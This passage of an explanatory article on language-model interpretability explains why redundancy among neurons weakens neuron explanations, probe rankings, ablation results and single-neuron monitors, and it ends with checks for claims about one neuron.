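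The intervention experiment tested whether the network uses the labeled neurons for the concept. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and swapped the activations of larger and larger groups of neurons.

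Choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random on most tasks, but better than chance for numbers. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test sentences worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. No single neuron changed the model's behavior on any task.

This is good evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong about when the neurons are active. A neuron that is active for every year has about the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so swapping the two values should do nothing, even if the network can't recognize years without that neuron. And if other neurons also encode the year, they still have their values for 2023 after the swap.

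The negative result for single neurons doesn't hold for every model and task either. Arora and colleagues switched Llama's answer from a capital to a state by rescaling one neuron, and Ahmad and colleagues found one neuron that accounted for more than half of the effect on a true-or-false verdict.

### Why rankings of important neurons are unstable

Another common approach starts with a concept, trains a probe to detect it, and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Redundancy makes such rankings unreliable. If two neurons always have the same activation *a*, the probe's score is

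$$w_1 a + w_2 a = (w_1 + w_2)\,a$$

If two neurons always have the same activation, predictions depend only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5 give identical predictions, but they rank the neurons differently.

Training usually adds a penalty on large weights, and the type of penalty affects the ranking. An L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' sizes, is 10 for all three pairs, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If one neuron is even slightly less noisy, training with an L1 penalty tends to give it nearly all the weight, and a different sample of data could shift that weight to the other neuron. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is 100 for the unequal pairs and 50 for the equal one, so it favors sharing the weight. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) accordingly describes L1 as suited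 to finding a few specialized neurons and L2 as suited to finding groups.

Sharing weight among identical neurons creates another problem, because a neuron ranks lower the more copies it has. If 20 identical neurons share a total weight of 10, each has a weight of 0.5. A neuron with no copies and a weight of 2 then ranks above all of them, although the group matters five times as much.

Neurons don't have to be identical for this to happen. In ordinary linear regression with two neurons, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by

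$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.99, this is about 50. The sum of the two weights is still easy to estimate, so the probe works well even though the individual weights are mostly noise.

Researchers often check these rankings by training a probe on the top-ranked neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed that good accuracy can come from a good probe rather than a good ranking. They tested this on multilingual BERT with 156 combinations of language, layer and grammatical property, such as tense or gender. Each layer has 768 coordinates, which they call neurons. In about half of the combinations, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another did with its own supposedly best ranking.

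They also proposed a ranking that needs no probe. It scores each neuron separately by how much its average activation differs between, say, past and present tense. Copies then all get the same high score, so they no longer lower one another's rank. But the top 20 neurons might all be copies of the same signal, and a neuron with different information could come 21st.

Fan and colleagues compared six ranking methods and found that the best ones agreed on more than 60% of their top neurons. This agreement means the rankings aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the network keeps the concept in those neurons. On BERT, probes for parts of speech reached 95% to 98% accuracy with 100 chosen neurons and 92% with 100 random ones. The choice mattered more with 30 neurons, where accuracy was 91% to 95% for chosen neurons and 81% for random ones. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the random neurons'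 success to probes that memorize the task. They also point out that different sets of neurons can represent the same concept, so there is no single correct list to check a ranking against.

### Editing, ablation and monitoring

Removing the neuron whose label best matches a concept may not remove the concept from the model. Other neurons may carry the same information, and later layers may already use them. Even if later layers ignore those neurons, further training could let the model use them.

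It is also a mistake to conclude from a failed ablation that a neuron is irrelevant. Antverg and Belinkov could typically set about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 of multilingual BERT to zero without changing the words it predicted. In layers 7 and 12, they could do this with 200 to 300. They then tried shifting coordinates towards a different grammatical value:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(q'_i - q_i)$$

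Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the coordinate's activation, *q<sub>i</sub>* is its average for the original value (such as feminine), *q'<sub>i</sub>* is its average for the new value (masculine), and α<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the shift, up to 8 for the top-ranked coordinate.

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates made 49% of the model's predictions wrong. In 37% of all predictions, the model kept the right word but gave it the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of the errors was a change of gender.

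Redundancy can explain why zeroing a few neurons changes little while shifting them changes a lot. Suppose 20 coordinates each add 1 to a score for feminine words and −1 for masculine words. A feminine word then scores 20. Setting five coordinates to zero leaves 15, so the word stays feminine. Shifting the same five toward masculine by eight times the normal difference of 2 subtracts 5 × 16 = 80, and the total becomes −60. The network responds to these five coordinates, although it doesn't need them to classify the word as feminine.

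But a shift of normal size would add only −10, and the word would still be feminine. So the experiment shows that a small group of coordinates can override the rest when its values are exaggerated, but not that it decides the gender in ordinary use. These coordinates are also part of the layer's output, which has a nearly non-privileged basis, so the result is better evidence about redundancy than about whether neurons have concepts of their own.

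A monitor that watches one neuron to detect the concept in its label has a similar weakness. At the average precision that Huang and colleagues measured, the neuron would stay inactive for 36% of the phrases that fit, though the model could still recognize those phrases through other neurons. If five neurons each missed 36% independently, all five would miss only 0.6%. But if each also gave false alarms on 1% of other phrases, again independently, a monitor that any of the five could trigger would give false alarms on 4.9% of them. Duplicates also tend to miss the same cases, so the real benefit would usually be smaller.

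### Explaining a group instead

Redundancy is less of an obstacle when explaining groups of neurons rather than single neurons. The six neurons that make a model continue "an" with a vowel sound have a clear joint function, though the model can lose any one of them without losing that function. The claim that this group selects words that fit after "an" can be true of its activity, contribution and location, at least within the layers tested. Huang and colleagues are also more optimistic about explaining how groups of neurons act together than about explaining neurons one at a time.

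Researchers can also automate explanations of groups of neurons. *ADAG* (2026) gives each cluster of neurons two descriptions, one for the input tokens that activate it and one for the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. A simulator can use the output description to predict, on a scale from −10 to 10, how strongly a neuron promotes or suppresses each possible continuation. This tests the contribution reading, which the original simulation score does not test.

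A group explanation also has to state how the members combine. Zhang, Lin and colleagues define a group by the inputs that activate all of its members:

$$\theta_M = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

where *M* is the group and *N<sub>i</sub>* is the set of inputs that activate neuron *i*. The two neurons in the earlier overlapping layer form a group of this kind for beds. Such groups can also represent many more concepts: ten neurons have ten single-neuron sets but 45 pairs. But every member is indispensable, because without the oven neuron the group would also include billiard tables. In the "an" group, by contrast, the members' effects add up and any five are enough. A list of members with one label would not distinguish these two cases.

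Explaining neurons as a group is most useful when the group is small and it is clear which neurons belong to it. If almost any 16 neurons can detect a concept about as well as the best 16, there is no particular group to label, and a direction across the whole layer may describe the concept better.

### Checks for a claim about one neuron

A good test on varied inputs is enough to support a description of when a neuron is active. Anyone who also claims that the network uses the neuron for a concept, or stores the concept there, should make four further checks.

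1. **Search for duplicates.** Compare the neuron's activations with those of every other neuron in the layer, and try to predict them from a weighted sum of the others. The second step matters because many weakly correlated neurons can together replace one. Then train a probe for the concept on the layer without the neuron. If the probe still works on new inputs and fails on random labels, information that identifies the concept is also available elsewhere.

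2. **Remove the neuron alone and together with its duplicates.** Choose the group on one set of inputs, measure the damage on another, and compare it with the damage from random groups of the same size. If only the joint removal does harm, the location claim belongs to the group. If neither does, later layers may still be compensating.

3. **Measure the effect on each class.** Overall accuracy can hide the damage, as it did for the bed neuron. Before looking at the results, name the classes that should suffer and some that should not change, so that a chance drop in one class doesn't count as confirmation.

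4. **Compare the result with random and rotated baselines.** Give the neuron a description that belongs to another neuron and score it again. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) did this for GPT-2 XL neurons with five descriptions each. The measure was how well a neuron's activation separated texts about the described concept from other texts, with 0.5 as chance. The best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, and the best of five wrong ones still scored 0.65. Averaging over all five instead of keeping the best lowered the score for wrong descriptions to 0.52, so most of the 0.65 came from picking the winner. A network with random weights is another useful baseline, since Chen cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which automated metrics gave good scores even to features from untrained transformers. Finally, rotate the layer at random and repeat the search for the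 concept among the new coordinates. If they match it as well as the neuron does, the neuron's label may still be accurate, but there is no reason to single out that neuron.
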